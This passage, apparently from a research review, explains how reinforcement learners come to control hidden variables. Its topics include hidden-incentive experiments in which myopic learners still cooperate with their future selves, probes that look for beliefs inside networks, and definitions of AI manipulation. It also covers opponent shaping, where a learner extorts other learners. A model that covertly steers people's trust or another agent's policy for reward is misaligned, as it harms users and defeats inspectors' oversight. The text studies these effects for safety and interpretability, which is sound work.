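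Williams describes such methods as measuring the correlation between variations in behaviour and variations in reward, which makes them general but slow. According to Williams, the version for delayed rewards is especially slow because it spreads credit or blame evenly over all past steps. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average of recent returns, usually makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction. The proof covers only the average update. A learner can still get stuck at a policy that is better than similar policies but not the best overall, and Williams notes that even a simple two-action learner has some chance of settling on the worse action.

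*Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (Baxter and Bartlett, 2011) extended the method to tasks that go on indefinitely. Its algorithm requires no knowledge of the underlying state. It multiplies an action's credit for a reward by a number β, less than 1, for each step the reward is delayed. The gradient estimate is close to the true gradient if 1/(1 − β) exceeds the mixing time, which is roughly how many steps it takes for the starting state to stop affecting the process. A β of 0.99 therefore works for mixing times up to about 100 steps. A hidden variable that changes slowly, as trust often does, may need a β closer to 1, which makes the estimates noisier.

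### A game with one hidden bit

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, designed a game in which the only thing worth controlling is hidden. It is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. At each step the agent cooperates or defects, and it never observes anything. The hidden state is its last action. The reward is 1 if the last action was "cooperate", minus 1/2 if the agent cooperates now, minus a further 1/2 in every case:

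| Last action (hidden) | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the hidden state is, defecting earns 1/2 more at the present step. It also costs 1 at the next step.

The paper doesn't print the following sums, but they follow from its reward rule. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability p at every step. On average it receives p for its last action and pays p/2 for its present one, so its average reward is

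p − p/2 − 1/2 = (p − 1)/2

This rises from −1/2 for an agent that always defects to 0 for one that always cooperates, so the full gradient with respect to p is +1/2. A myopic learner treats the hidden state as fixed and counts only the immediate loss of reward from cooperating, so its gradient is −1/2. Its policy therefore moves toward defection at the same rate that a learner following the full gradient moves toward cooperation.

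In the cases in between, the outcome depends on the discount factor γ. One extra act of cooperation reduces reward by 1/2 now and adds 1 at the next step, which is worth γ after discounting, so it increases the return only if γ is greater than 1/2. If the benefit came d steps later, γ to the power d would have to exceed 1/2. This allows delays of up to 6 steps at γ = 0.9, 68 steps at γ = 0.99 and 692 steps at γ = 0.999. A larger benefit allows a longer delay, so one ten times the immediate loss would still outweigh it after 21 steps at γ = 0.9.

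In the game, the benefit comes once. A change in trust or opinion might last, and then even a small benefit can add up. Suppose an action lowers the immediate reward by 1/2 and raises every later reward by b. The discounted total of the later increases is bγ/(1 − γ), which exceeds 1/2 if b is more than about 0.056 at γ = 0.9, or about 0.005 at γ = 0.99. A learner with a long horizon therefore has reason to make small, lasting changes that a learner with a short horizon would ignore.

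### How bootstrapping can hide the effect

A high discount factor is not always enough for a learner to control a hidden variable. Q-learning bootstraps, meaning that it updates each value estimate using its own estimate for the next step. This is sound when the agent sees the full state, but when part of the state is hidden, the estimate for the next observation can leave out what the action changed.

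*Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments* (2022) proves that Q-learning based on an agent's own summary of its history converges under a fixed, randomized policy, and gives the values it converges to. Each one is the average immediate reward for that summary and action, plus γ times the average value of the best action at the next summary. In the game, an agent without memory has only one summary, an empty one. Its two estimates therefore satisfy

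Q(cooperate) = r̄(cooperate) + γ max Q

Q(defect) = r̄(defect) + γ max Q

where r̄ is the average immediate reward and max Q is the larger of the two estimates. The second term is identical in both lines, so it cannot affect which action looks better. If successive actions are independent and the agent cooperates with probability p, then r̄(cooperate) is p − 1 and r̄(defect) is p − 1/2. Defecting looks better by 1/2 at any γ, even 0.999. The reward for having cooperated does arrive, but a step later, when it raises the estimate of whichever action the agent takes then.

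Q-learning converges here, but on the wrong action. Kara and Yüksel cite earlier work proving that it converges under mild conditions when it uses only the latest observation.

If the agent remembers its last action, it has two summaries instead of one, so its next summary depends on whether it cooperates or defects now. At γ = 0.9, the estimates after a cooperative step are 0 for cooperating and −0.4 for defecting. After a defection, they are −1 and −1.4. Cooperating is better by 0.4 in both cases, and by γ − 1/2 in general, which agrees with the earlier sum. One bit of memory is enough because the hidden state is the agent's own last action.

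The other remedy is to base value estimates on more of the rewards that actually follow. *The act of remembering* (2020) contrasts one-step estimates with Monte Carlo estimates, which average complete returns. For a memoryless policy in a POMDP, Monte Carlo estimates are noisy but converge to the true values, while one-step estimates are less noisy but may converge to the wrong values. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* shows how large this error can be with a tiger example, in which the agent can read the labels on two doors but sees only darkness inside either room. One door leads to treasure and the other to a tiger, but at γ = 0.9 the one-step method values both at 4.5 because it calculates both from the same average value for "dark".

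Many algorithms mix the two kinds of estimate using a number λ between 0 and 1, where 0 is the one-step method and 1 is Monte Carlo. In *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (2024), Allen, Kirtland and colleagues proved that estimates with different λ always agree when the agent sees the full state, and almost always disagree in a broad class of POMDPs. A learner can therefore detect that something is hidden without knowing what it is or what the possible states are. Allen and colleagues then trained recurrent agents to reduce this disagreement as well as earn reward. These agents often did significantly better than ordinary recurrent agents, and never worse.

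In the two-state game, a memoryless learner that mixes estimates in this way multiplies the next step's reward by γλ instead of γ, so it learns to cooperate only if γλ exceeds 1/2. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the longest delay at which it still learns to cooperate falls from 68 steps to 11. A learner's effective horizon can be much shorter than one would expect from its discount factor, unless its memory or observations contain some information about what it changed.

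How far memory helps outside simple games is less clear. *The act of remembering* reports that larger memories tend to remove the misleading estimates. Hasinoff describes a method that adds memory only where it improves the prediction of reward, but the method has trouble discovering uses for memories longer than one step. A recent preprint found a case in which memory made no difference. Gözel (2026), in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, studied an agent that tries to keep one quantity steady while a second quantity, which it never sees, keeps disturbing the first. The best memoryless policy incurs a penalty only 10.4% higher than an ideal controller's. A one-step actor-critic learner does not find this policy, because its average update is zero only at a policy that reacts fifteen times as strongly to what it sees and incurs a penalty 35% higher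 than the best memoryless policy's.

The hidden disturbance keeps replacing the movement that the agent removes, so the visible quantity drifts almost like a random walk. The critic has no term for the disturbance, so it attributes the persistence to the visible quantity and rates large values as far worse than they are. Six learners that started at the best memoryless policy all moved away from it, although Gözel doesn't claim that they would ever reach the 35% point. In experiments with neural networks, giving the agent memory did not help, but having it look further ahead before relying on its own estimates did. Gözel does not conclude that memory is useless in general, but the result suggests that bootstrapping can hide a hidden variable's effects and also distort how a learner responds to that variable.

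### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

Two learners can play the same game, and one can learn to cooperate while the other learns to defect. Krueger and colleagues introduced terms to describe this. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, that learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually performs the behaviour. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*.

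In the two-state game, there is an incentive to cooperate because cooperation raises the average reward. This incentive is revealed to a policy-gradient learner with γ = 0.9 but hidden from one with γ = 0. It is also hidden from memoryless one-step Q-learning if successive actions are independent. Whether a particular learner pursues the incentive depends on how its training went.

When a system in an experiment doesn't manipulate a hidden variable, the incentive to do so may be hidden from the system, or the system may have been too small, trained too briefly or unlucky. More training would change the outcome only in the second case. Hiding the incentive doesn't prevent the system from changing the variable. Krueger and colleagues point out that a system with no incentive to change people's preferences may still change them incidentally, and that it has no incentive to preserve them either.

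Krueger and colleagues were mainly concerned with systems that improve their results by changing their own future inputs, such as a recommender that makes its users easier to predict. They call this auto-induced distributional shift. A designer might try to prevent it by making the learner myopic, since changing future inputs can only improve future performance. They devised two tests of whether this works. Both are simple enough that a learner should pursue the incentive to change its future inputs if that incentive is revealed to it.

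### Two tests of myopic learners

The first test is a prediction task. At each step the learner predicts two random numbers, both with an average of zero, and its loss is the squared error. If the learner ignores how its predictions affect later numbers, its best prediction is zero for both. However, if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will have no variance at the next step and will be easy to predict. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error and removes the first number's variance from the error one step later, so it lowers the total loss if that variance is greater than 0.25. The learner receives no inputs and never observes the state that its prediction changes.

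The second test is the two-state game. The learner uses REINFORCE with γ = 0, and passes if it mostly defects.

The plain learners passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way of tuning a learner's settings. It trains many learners in parallel and, after every interval of T steps, replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best-performing 20%. It also randomly changes their settings, in this case the learning rate. The individual learners were still myopic, with the same losses and rewards as before. The population was scored only on the last step of each interval.

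With this addition, the learners often failed both tests, sacrificing accuracy now for easier predictions later and cooperating with their future selves. Failures were more common with larger populations and shorter intervals. A larger population is more likely to contain a learner that happens to do well by cooperating, and shorter intervals give the selection step more chances to copy it. Krueger and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated news feed and tested a countermeasure that moves learners between copies of the environment.

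### Why myopic learners cooperated

Krueger and colleagues suggest two causes and tested each in a separate experiment. One is that the selection step optimizes over a longer period than the learners do. A learner that has cooperated throughout an interval ends it in a good hidden state, which raises its score. To test this, they replaced the selection step with a second REINFORCE learner, which adjusted the policy to maximize the total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1.

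This cannot explain why population-based training also produced cooperation at T = 1, when selection is based on a single step. The other suggested cause is a correlation between a learner's policy and its hidden state. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated at the last step too, so it is probably receiving the benefit now. Selection can therefore favour such learners without taking future rewards into account.

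Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so the selection step copies it over another agent. At the next step the copy earns 1/2, but the original defector earns −1/2 because its own last action was a defection, so the selection step replaces it with the copy. Krueger and colleagues end the example here and describe it as a repeating cycle. But if the same rule runs for a few more steps with no new switches, all five agents cooperate again, because both defectors now earn −1/2 and the selection step replaces them with cooperators one at a time. A defector is ahead for only one step after it switches, which is too short for defection to take over the population.

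Krueger and colleagues tested the second cause alone by using Q-learning with γ = 0 and no population. The agent usually chose the action with the higher estimated value and otherwise chose at random. In 3 of the first 5 runs, it kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. It did so in 10 of the full set of 30 runs, which included the first 5.

The earlier result that one-step Q-learning misses the benefit assumed that the agent's actions were independent of one another. Here, the agent tends to repeat itself, so most of its experience of cooperating comes after cooperating, which earns 0, and much of its experience of defecting comes after defecting, which earns −1/2. The reward table suggests how cooperation can last. When a cooperating agent tries defecting, it earns 1/2, which raises the estimate for defecting. If that makes defecting its preferred action, the next defection earns −1/2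 and lowers the estimate again. In the runs where the agent kept cooperating, the two estimates stayed close together at around −0.07. In the other runs, they separated to about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating.

This failure occurred only when the experimenters gave the agent one artificial memory of a defection that earned −1/2 and started the game in the "cooperate" state. Without these, the agent always learned to defect. Cooperation persisted in runs of 50,000 steps, although Krueger and colleagues have no proof that it would last forever.

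When the cause is a longer optimization period, training responds to the action's real effect on later reward, as an ordinary policy-gradient learner with a high γ does. When the cause is correlation, the learner ends up controlling the hidden state even though its estimates don't measure that effect, and in another game the same correlation might favour a harmful action. In both cases, setting γ to 0 does not guarantee myopic behaviour, because other parts of the training process can also connect an action with its later results.

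### Conditions for control

For reward to teach a learner to control a hidden variable through the variable's effects, five conditions have to hold:

1. The agent's actions change the variable, or at least make some of its values more likely.
2. The variable affects later reward.
3. Training takes account of reward that far ahead. The discount factor, bootstrapping and the point at which a run ends can all cut this short, while selection between learners can extend it.
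4. The agent tries the behaviour during training.
5. There is enough data to tell the resulting gain from noise.

The incentive exists if the first two conditions hold and the gain outweighs the loss. The third condition determines whether the incentive is revealed, and the last two affect whether the learner pursues it. None of these conditions requires the learner to observe the variable, name it or predict how it will change. The Q-learning runs above are an exception to the third condition because they relied on correlation instead.

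The fourth condition can fail even for a simple behaviour. In the sales example, the average change to θ is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the probability of advising. A program that advises 1% of the time learns about 25 times more slowly than one that advises half the time, and one that never advises learns nothing about advice. If the behaviour consists of many steps that earn a reward only when all are completed, exploration may never produce it, as in the combination lock.

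How much data a learner needs depends on the size of the gain relative to the noise. Suppose a behaviour raises the return by 0.01, and returns have a standard deviation of 1. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the standard sample-size formula for comparing two averages requires about 157,000 episodes with the behaviour and as many without it. None of the papers above gives this figure. A policy-gradient learner faces the same noise, though it doesn't run this test. If it tries the behaviour half the time and subtracts the average return as a baseline, then after the same 314,000 episodes its accumulated movement in the right direction would be about 2.8 times the typical accumulated error.

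Looking further ahead makes this harder, because the return includes more rewards that the action doesn't affect. If the return adds up 100 independent rewards, each with a standard deviation of 1, its standard deviation is 10. Detecting the same gain then takes 100 times as many episodes, or about 15.7 million of each kind. A gain of 0.1 in the original example would take about 1,600 of each.

An online platform with a million sessions a day would collect the original 314,000 episodes in under eight hours. A single robot running nonstop at one episode a minute would need about seven months.

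## Does a trained network estimate the hidden state inside itself?

A learner doesn't need to start with a concept of a hidden variable to learn to control it, but it may develop something like one during training. "Model-free" describes the training algorithm, so the trained network may still contain a model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term "world model" for many things, and that one can view even an ordinary policy as implicitly containing a model.

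A network might estimate the current hidden state, such as whether a customer trusts it. It might also have the separate ability to predict how its actions change that state, such as how often advice wins a customer's trust.

We have some reason to expect a recurrent network to learn the estimate. It computes each memory vector from the previous one, the latest action and the latest observation, and a belief update likewise combines the previous belief with the latest action and observation. A network whose memory tracked the belief would also have the information it needs to choose good actions, but other summaries of the history might work as well. Earlier work suggested that animals predict reward by first forming beliefs. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) argue that this is only one way to deal with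 partial observability, and not the one that scales best to complex environments. In their simulations, a recurrent network that learned to predict reward also developed belief-like representations.

### How a probe works

Suppose a recurrent network has learned the tiger problem. The experimenters know the rules, so they can calculate the correct belief after every growl and record it with the network's memory vector. They then train a second model, called a probe, to predict the belief from the vector. If the probe is accurate on new runs, the vector contains information about the belief.

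A probe can also succeed when the network doesn't compute a belief, so experimenters use controls. One control is the same probe trained on the latest observation alone. In the tiger problem, this probe gets the same input after one growl on the left as after two in a row, so it can't distinguish a belief of 0.85 from one of 0.97. Another control uses a network whose training didn't require it to track the variable. Experimenters also prefer simple probes, because a powerful one could calculate the belief from a vector that only stored the history.

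Even with good controls, a probe's success can mean very little. The alternating agent in Singh and colleagues' two-state example remembers only its last action, yet a probe could decode the hidden state perfectly from that one bit. Whether the bit counts as an estimate depends partly on how we define "estimate".

Experimenters also can't tell from a probe whether the network uses the information. To find out, they have to change the network's activations and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

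### Beliefs in recurrent networks

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Belief states of POMDPs and internal states of recurrent RL agents*, trained five types of recurrent network with Q-learning. One task was a T-shaped maze. The agent's first observation indicates whether the treasure is up or down at the far end of a 50-step corridor. The corridor looks the same all the way to the junction, so the agent has to remember that observation. The agent gets a reward of 4 for finding the treasure and −0.1 for bumping into a wall.

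The researchers estimated the mutual information between the memory vector and the belief instead of using an ordinary probe. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Under the best policy in this maze, it cannot exceed 6.67 bits (log₂ 102), because the agent visits 102 states equally often. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits. No network with less than 5 bits achieved the maximum return, and the correlation between mutual information and return was 0.82.

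The agent can see when it has reached the junction, so it needs only one of those bits to turn the right way. Most of the rest concern its position in the corridor. That position doesn't change the best action, but it affects the return, since at γ = 0.98 the treasure is worth 1.46 from the start and 4 at the junction. Q-learning has to estimate these returns, but a policy-gradient learner doesn't, so it might remember less. Lambrechts and colleagues left policy-gradient learners for future work, though they expected similar results.

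In the basic maze, an agent that remembers everything is certain of its position. The other tasks involve uncertainty. In one, the agent moves in a random direction 30% of the time. In another, it climbs a mountain with only a noisy reading of its altitude, and in a harder version it doesn't know which way it is facing either. Mutual information and return rose together during training in all of these tasks, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.60. Both tend to rise with training, so the correlations don't prove that better beliefs caused better performance. But the types of network that performed best also tended to contain more information about the belief at the same stage of training.

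In a further experiment, the environment also had hidden variables that drifted at random and had no effect on reward, and the agent received noisy observations of them. As training went on, the memory vector came to contain less information about these irrelevant variables and more about the useful ones. With four irrelevant variables, however, it still contained more information about them than about the useful ones, because the irrelevant variables varied so much. Finding information about a variable in the memory vector therefore does not show that the agent acts on it.

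Another weakness of mutual information as a test is that a network could get a perfect score by storing the whole history, which determines the belief, without calculating anything. These networks lost information about irrelevant variables, which suggests that they were doing something more selective.

### A simulated human's anger

The hidden state can also be a simulated human's mood. In *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (Wichers, 2020), an agent presses a button to collect apples. If it takes too many, the human becomes angry and starts taking them back. The agent can switch on an electric fence that scares the human away, but the fence reduces the agent's reward at every step, so the best time to use it is just before the human gets angry.

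Wichers trained classifiers on only 50 labelled examples to predict whether the human was content rather than angry or scared off by the fence. The scores below are AUCs. An AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Input to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| The agent's activations | 0.93 |
| The single most informative activation | 0.88 |
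| The image that the agent sees | 0.80 |
| Activations of an agent that loses no reward when the human takes apples | 0.79 |
| A compressed version of the image | 0.60 |

The fourth row is the most useful control. That agent saw the same kind of images, but its reward did not depend on the human's mood, and its activations predicted the mood no better than the raw image did. The reward therefore seems to have made the difference.

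"Preferences" overstates what the classifier detected. The person's mood was only partly hidden, since the image showed how many apples the agent had collected, so a classifier trained on more than 50 examples might have learned to infer the mood from the image. The experiment still shows that an agent can learn to distinguish a person's moods without mood labels during its training, if the distinction affects its reward.

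### Plans inside a model-free agent

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) searched inside a recurrent network for predictions about the effects of actions. The network was trained by a model-free method on 250 million steps of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

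They trained one probe to predict, for every square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The smallest probes had only 160 parameters each. Probes given the agent's activations did far better than probes given the board itself, so the activations contained information about the agent's future moves.

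Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. In one example, the agent's activations first encoded a short route that turned out to be impossible, and then a longer one that worked. When Bush and colleagues altered the activations that encoded a plan, they could get the agent to carry out a different one, which is evidence that the agent used its plans.

The Sokoban experiment shows that a model-free algorithm can produce a network that predicts and compares the results of its own actions. It doesn't test whether a network forms beliefs about hidden state, because a Sokoban player sees the whole board.

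### Must a capable agent contain a model?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that some agents must contain a predictive model, however they were trained. The theorem covers a world with finitely many states and fixed rules, in which the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. The agent takes a goal as input and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible.

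Anyone who can query such an agent can then estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose the sales program could see trust and had to advise a wary customer 20 times. Before starting, it must bet that the advice will work at most k times or that it will work more than k times. A program that always picks the likelier bet switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches 10 if advice works half the time, or 14 if it works 70% of the time. The point where it switches therefore reveals how well advice works.

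For P = 0.5 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.07 for a perfect agent and 0.10 for one that succeeds half as often as a perfect agent. For P = 0.01, even a perfect agent's error can be 0.014, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent need not represent rare events accurately. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed some goals completely, so the guarantee placed no limit on their error. The average error still shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

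Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that pursues only immediate goals need not contain any model. The sales program also falls outside their theorem, because its only goal is to earn money and the theorem requires competence at many goals. Nor does the theorem show that an agent uses its model, for instance to plan.

They left partial observability as an open problem, and three papers addressed it in 2026. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act randomly and don't see the state. The extension holds even if every state looks the same, but only because the goals refer to the true hidden states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. The best policy in the proof places its bet and then moves at random. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer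 to observations instead.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) does use observations. The agent bets on what it will observe after a given series of actions. Nayebi proves that it will lose many bets if its memory is the same after histories that call for opposite bets.

In the tiger problem, for example, suppose one agent hears left, left, right and another hears left, right, right. The last growl is the same, but the first agent should believe the tiger is on the left with probability 0.85, and the second with probability 0.15. The next growl will come from the left with probability 0.745 for the first agent and 0.255 for the second. If an agent has the same memory after both histories and bets on which side the next growl will come from, it wins half its bets on average, although it could have won 74.5%. An agent that wins much more than half must have a memory that distinguishes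 the two histories.

This requirement applies only to distinctions that the bets test. The agent also doesn't need to know the probabilities, since it can bet correctly on the more likely outcome without knowing how likely that outcome is. Nayebi shows that one can recover the probabilities by also having the agent choose between each bet and lotteries with known odds.

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, reach a similar conclusion about ordinary actions. If two hidden conditions require different actions in the same visible situation, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have a memory that differs between them. The memory doesn't have to differ if one action works in both. The proof assumes that the hidden condition stays fixed for the whole run, so it doesn't cover variables that the agent can change.

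### Behaviour that only looks model-based

The theorems show that some information must be in memory, but that information can be very simple. Psychologists encountered this problem with the two-step task, which they use to test whether a person or animal is relying on a model. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) simulated several strategies on a simplified version of the task. Action A leads to place a 80% of the time and otherwise to place b, and action B does the reverse. At any time, one place gives a reward on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these reward rates swap every so often.

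Suppose an agent chooses A, happens to land in b and gets a reward. A simple model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because A was followed by a reward. An agent that knows B usually leads to b will switch to B. Researchers have therefore treated the switch as a sign that the agent has a model.

But an agent can learn the switch as a habit. One of the simulated agents remembered only where it had just been and whether it had received a reward there. It learned by trial and error which action earned the most reward in each of the four possible situations, for example "after a reward in b, choose B". Another agent estimated which place was currently better and used a fixed rule to act on that estimate. Both produced behaviour that standard analyses would classify as model-based, and both earned more reward than the simple model-free learner. Neither used a model of where actions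 lead when it chose, and only the second explicitly estimated the hidden state.

If a sales program gives advice at the right moments, we therefore can't tell from its behaviour alone whether it estimates trust, predicts the effect of advice or has learned a few good habits.

### What a representation adds

An agent doesn't need to represent a hidden variable if the same action is best whatever the variable's value. In the counting example, a policy that always picks A drives the hidden count to its maximum without any memory. But when the best action depends on the hidden state, an agent that can estimate the state can do better.

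Suppose half of the sales program's customers are wary at the start and half are trusting, with two steps per customer and γ = 0.9. As before, a wary customer is worth 4.95 if the program advises first and 1.9 if it pitches twice. Assuming advice does no harm, a trusting customer is worth 9 if the program advises first and 19 if it pitches twice.

| Policy | Average return |
|---|---|
| Advise everyone first | 6.98 |
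| Pitch twice to everyone | 10.45 |
| Advise only the wary customers first | 11.98 |

A program that can't tell its customers apart does best to pitch to everyone without first building trust, unless more than 77% of them are wary. A program that can recognise wary customers gains by building their trust, however few they are, much as some language models have learned to single out susceptible users. It doesn't have to be certain, because advising first is the better choice whenever its belief that a particular customer is wary exceeds 0.77.

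Inspectors could also look for a representation of trust inside the program. After interviewing a few dozen customers about their trust in the program, they could train a probe on its activations, as Wichers did with 50 examples. They could then alter the activations that encode trust and check whether the program changes from pitching to advising, much as Bush and colleagues did with activations that encode plans.

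A probe that finds nothing provides much weaker evidence. The probe may be too simple, or the program may advise everyone first because most of its customers are wary. In the second case, the program would be changing customers' trust without any record of trust in the network, so inspectors would have to measure the customers to detect the change.

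## Have such learners steered other agents and people in experiments?

Measuring the customers' trust would show whether the program had changed it, but not whether the program had manipulated them. Almost any program that deals with people influences hidden variables such as trust, if only by accident. A program controls such a variable if it has learned to push the variable reliably towards values that raise the program's return. Manipulation requires more than control, and researchers disagree about what else it requires.

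### What counts as manipulation

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts existing definitions of manipulation by four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. An incentive, in the sense used earlier, isn't manipulation on its own, because the system may never learn to pursue it.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues argue that influence a person knows about is persuasion if they agree to it and coercion if they don't. It is less clear what the person must be unaware of for influence to count as covert. A shopper may know that a program chooses the offers but not what its designers trained it to maximise. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation, but one that can backfire in some cases.

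To judge whether a system has harmed people, we need to compare them with a baseline. How they were before they used the system is a poor baseline because it makes every change look like damage, and people change anyway, often for the better. We can instead estimate how they would have changed without the system. But "without" a news feed could mean a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no feed at all, and Carroll and colleagues point out that choosing among these is a value judgement.

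Intent is the hardest of the four to apply to a learner with no concept of a mind. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. One of the stricter definitions they review, which Ashton based on criminal law, requires that the system had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from the result. The sales program has alternatives and benefits from customers' trust, but it never observes that trust, and it foresees nothing unless training happened to produce a predictive model inside it. It could therefore win customers' trust without intending to under this definition.

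Other definitions refer to the system's own model of the world, which is hard to find in a model-free learner. Even if inspectors found one, it might not divide the world into beliefs, preferences and moods as people do. Carroll and colleagues warn that a system's planning may have the effect of influencing a mind without looking like planning to do so.

They take a test from Kenton and colleagues that doesn't require looking inside the system. A system passes if it would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. If we retrained the sales program on customers whose trust never responds to advice, it would learn to stop advising, so the training process passes. A finished program whose weights no longer change would keep advising, so it fails.

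Carroll and colleagues think a definition of manipulation that leaves out intent altogether is also too lax. It would count a program that tries actions at random during training and might once do something covert and harmful that happens to earn reward. The distinction between having an incentive and pursuing it helps here. A trained system that reliably pursues an incentive to change people, covertly and to their harm, does what the word "manipulation" is meant to describe, whether or not anything in it resembles a plan. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective that the user can't see, which requires neither intent nor harm.

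### Shaping another learner

The simplest agent to experiment on is another program. In opponent shaping, one learner tries to influence how another learner changes. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) trained such a learner by trial and error, without giving it the opponent's learning rule or rewards.

They used two games, one inside the other. The inner game is a repeated prisoner's dilemma with these rewards for the player choosing the row:

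| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1 | −3 |
| Defect | 0 | −2 |

A policy for this game consists of a few probabilities, such as the chance of cooperating after both players cooperated. The opponent is usually a "naive learner", which adjusts its policy after each inner game to raise its own return and treats the other player as a fixed part of the world. Two naive learners end up defecting almost all the time and average −1.98 each.

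In the outer game, each step is a whole inner game. The shaper's action is to choose the policy it will use in the next inner game, and its reward is the return from that game. The opponent then updates its policy before the next step. After 100 steps, a new opponent replaces the old one. The shaper learns to maximise its total reward over all 100 steps, so losing some inner games can be worthwhile if it teaches the opponent to play in a way that raises the shaper's later returns.

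| Opponent | Shaper's average reward | Opponent's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| LOLA, which allows for its opponent's next update | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| Another shaper | −1.01 | −1.01 |

Against the two other kinds of learner, the shaper earned more than the −1 that mutual cooperation gives. The naive learner earned less than the −2 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. The shaper first played tit-for-tat, copying the opponent's previous move, until the opponent cooperated often. It then alternated between plain defection and something close to extortion, so the opponent's tendency to cooperate rose and fell. Because the opponent learned in small steps, the shaper could gain by defecting until the opponent adapted.

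Extortion here has the exact meaning that Press and Dyson worked out in 2012. Suppose a player cooperates 80% of the time after its opponent has cooperated, and always defects after its opponent has defected. An opponent that always defects gets −2, while one that always cooperates gets 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−3) = −1.4. The opponent therefore gains 0.6 by cooperating, but the extortioner gains twice as much, because its reward rises from −2 to −0.8. However the opponent plays, the extortioner's long-run gain over −2 is twice the opponent's. Lu and colleagues found that their shaper approximated a strategy of this kind, and averaged −0.71, against an opponent that could see the shaper's next policy and play the best response.

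Lu and colleagues trained the shaper with two algorithms, and these scores are the better result for each opponent. The shaper beat LOLA when trained with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the best of many policies. With a policy-gradient method, the two players scored nearly the same, at −1.03 and −1.02. In the game of chicken, where both players lose heavily if neither swerves, LOLA beat the shaper by 0.87 to −0.94 by refusing to swerve early. The shaper won only when Lu and colleagues also let it learn its opening policy.

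The prisoner's dilemma is also not a clean case of hidden state, because Lu and colleagues showed the shaper the opponent's current policy at every outer step and hid only the rule by which the opponent learned. They hid the policy as well in the Coin Game. Two players collect coins on a 3-by-3 grid, and each gets 1 for any coin it takes and loses 2 when the other takes a coin of its colour. The shaper used a recurrent network and saw only what had happened in earlier games. It scored 44.26 against an ordinary learner's −24.62, whereas two ordinary learners playing each other scored about 4 each. Over successive games, the ordinary learner became more likely to pick up coins of its own colour and leave the shaper's coins alone. The model-free shaper had changed a hidden variable, the other learner's policy, that it knew only through its effects.

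*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) later confirmed that memory matters by testing a related method on matching pennies, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A shaper whose memory extended across games won 0.9 per round, while one that remembered only one step won about 0 because the opponent could switch to random play between games. Against ordinary learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, every shaping method tested learned something like extortion. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) describes the same pattern in Lu and colleagues' method, which commonly learns to exploit naive learners but learns reciprocity when two shapers train against each other.

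The shaper has an advantage because it has trained on a long series of opponents, while each new opponent starts untrained. A platform that has dealt with millions of users has a similar advantage over someone who has just signed up, although that person, unlike an untrained opponent, may have encountered the same tactics elsewhere.

### Robots that learn a partner's strategy

In robotics, the hidden variable is often what another driver or player is going to do. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) combined a model-free learner with a small predictive model. One network takes the last interaction and summarises the other agent's next strategy in eight numbers. A second network is trained to predict the coming observations and rewards from those numbers, so they have to carry useful information. The robot is not given a list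 of possible strategies, but it has a built-in place to store one, so it starts with more of a concept of a strategy than a purely model-free learner does.

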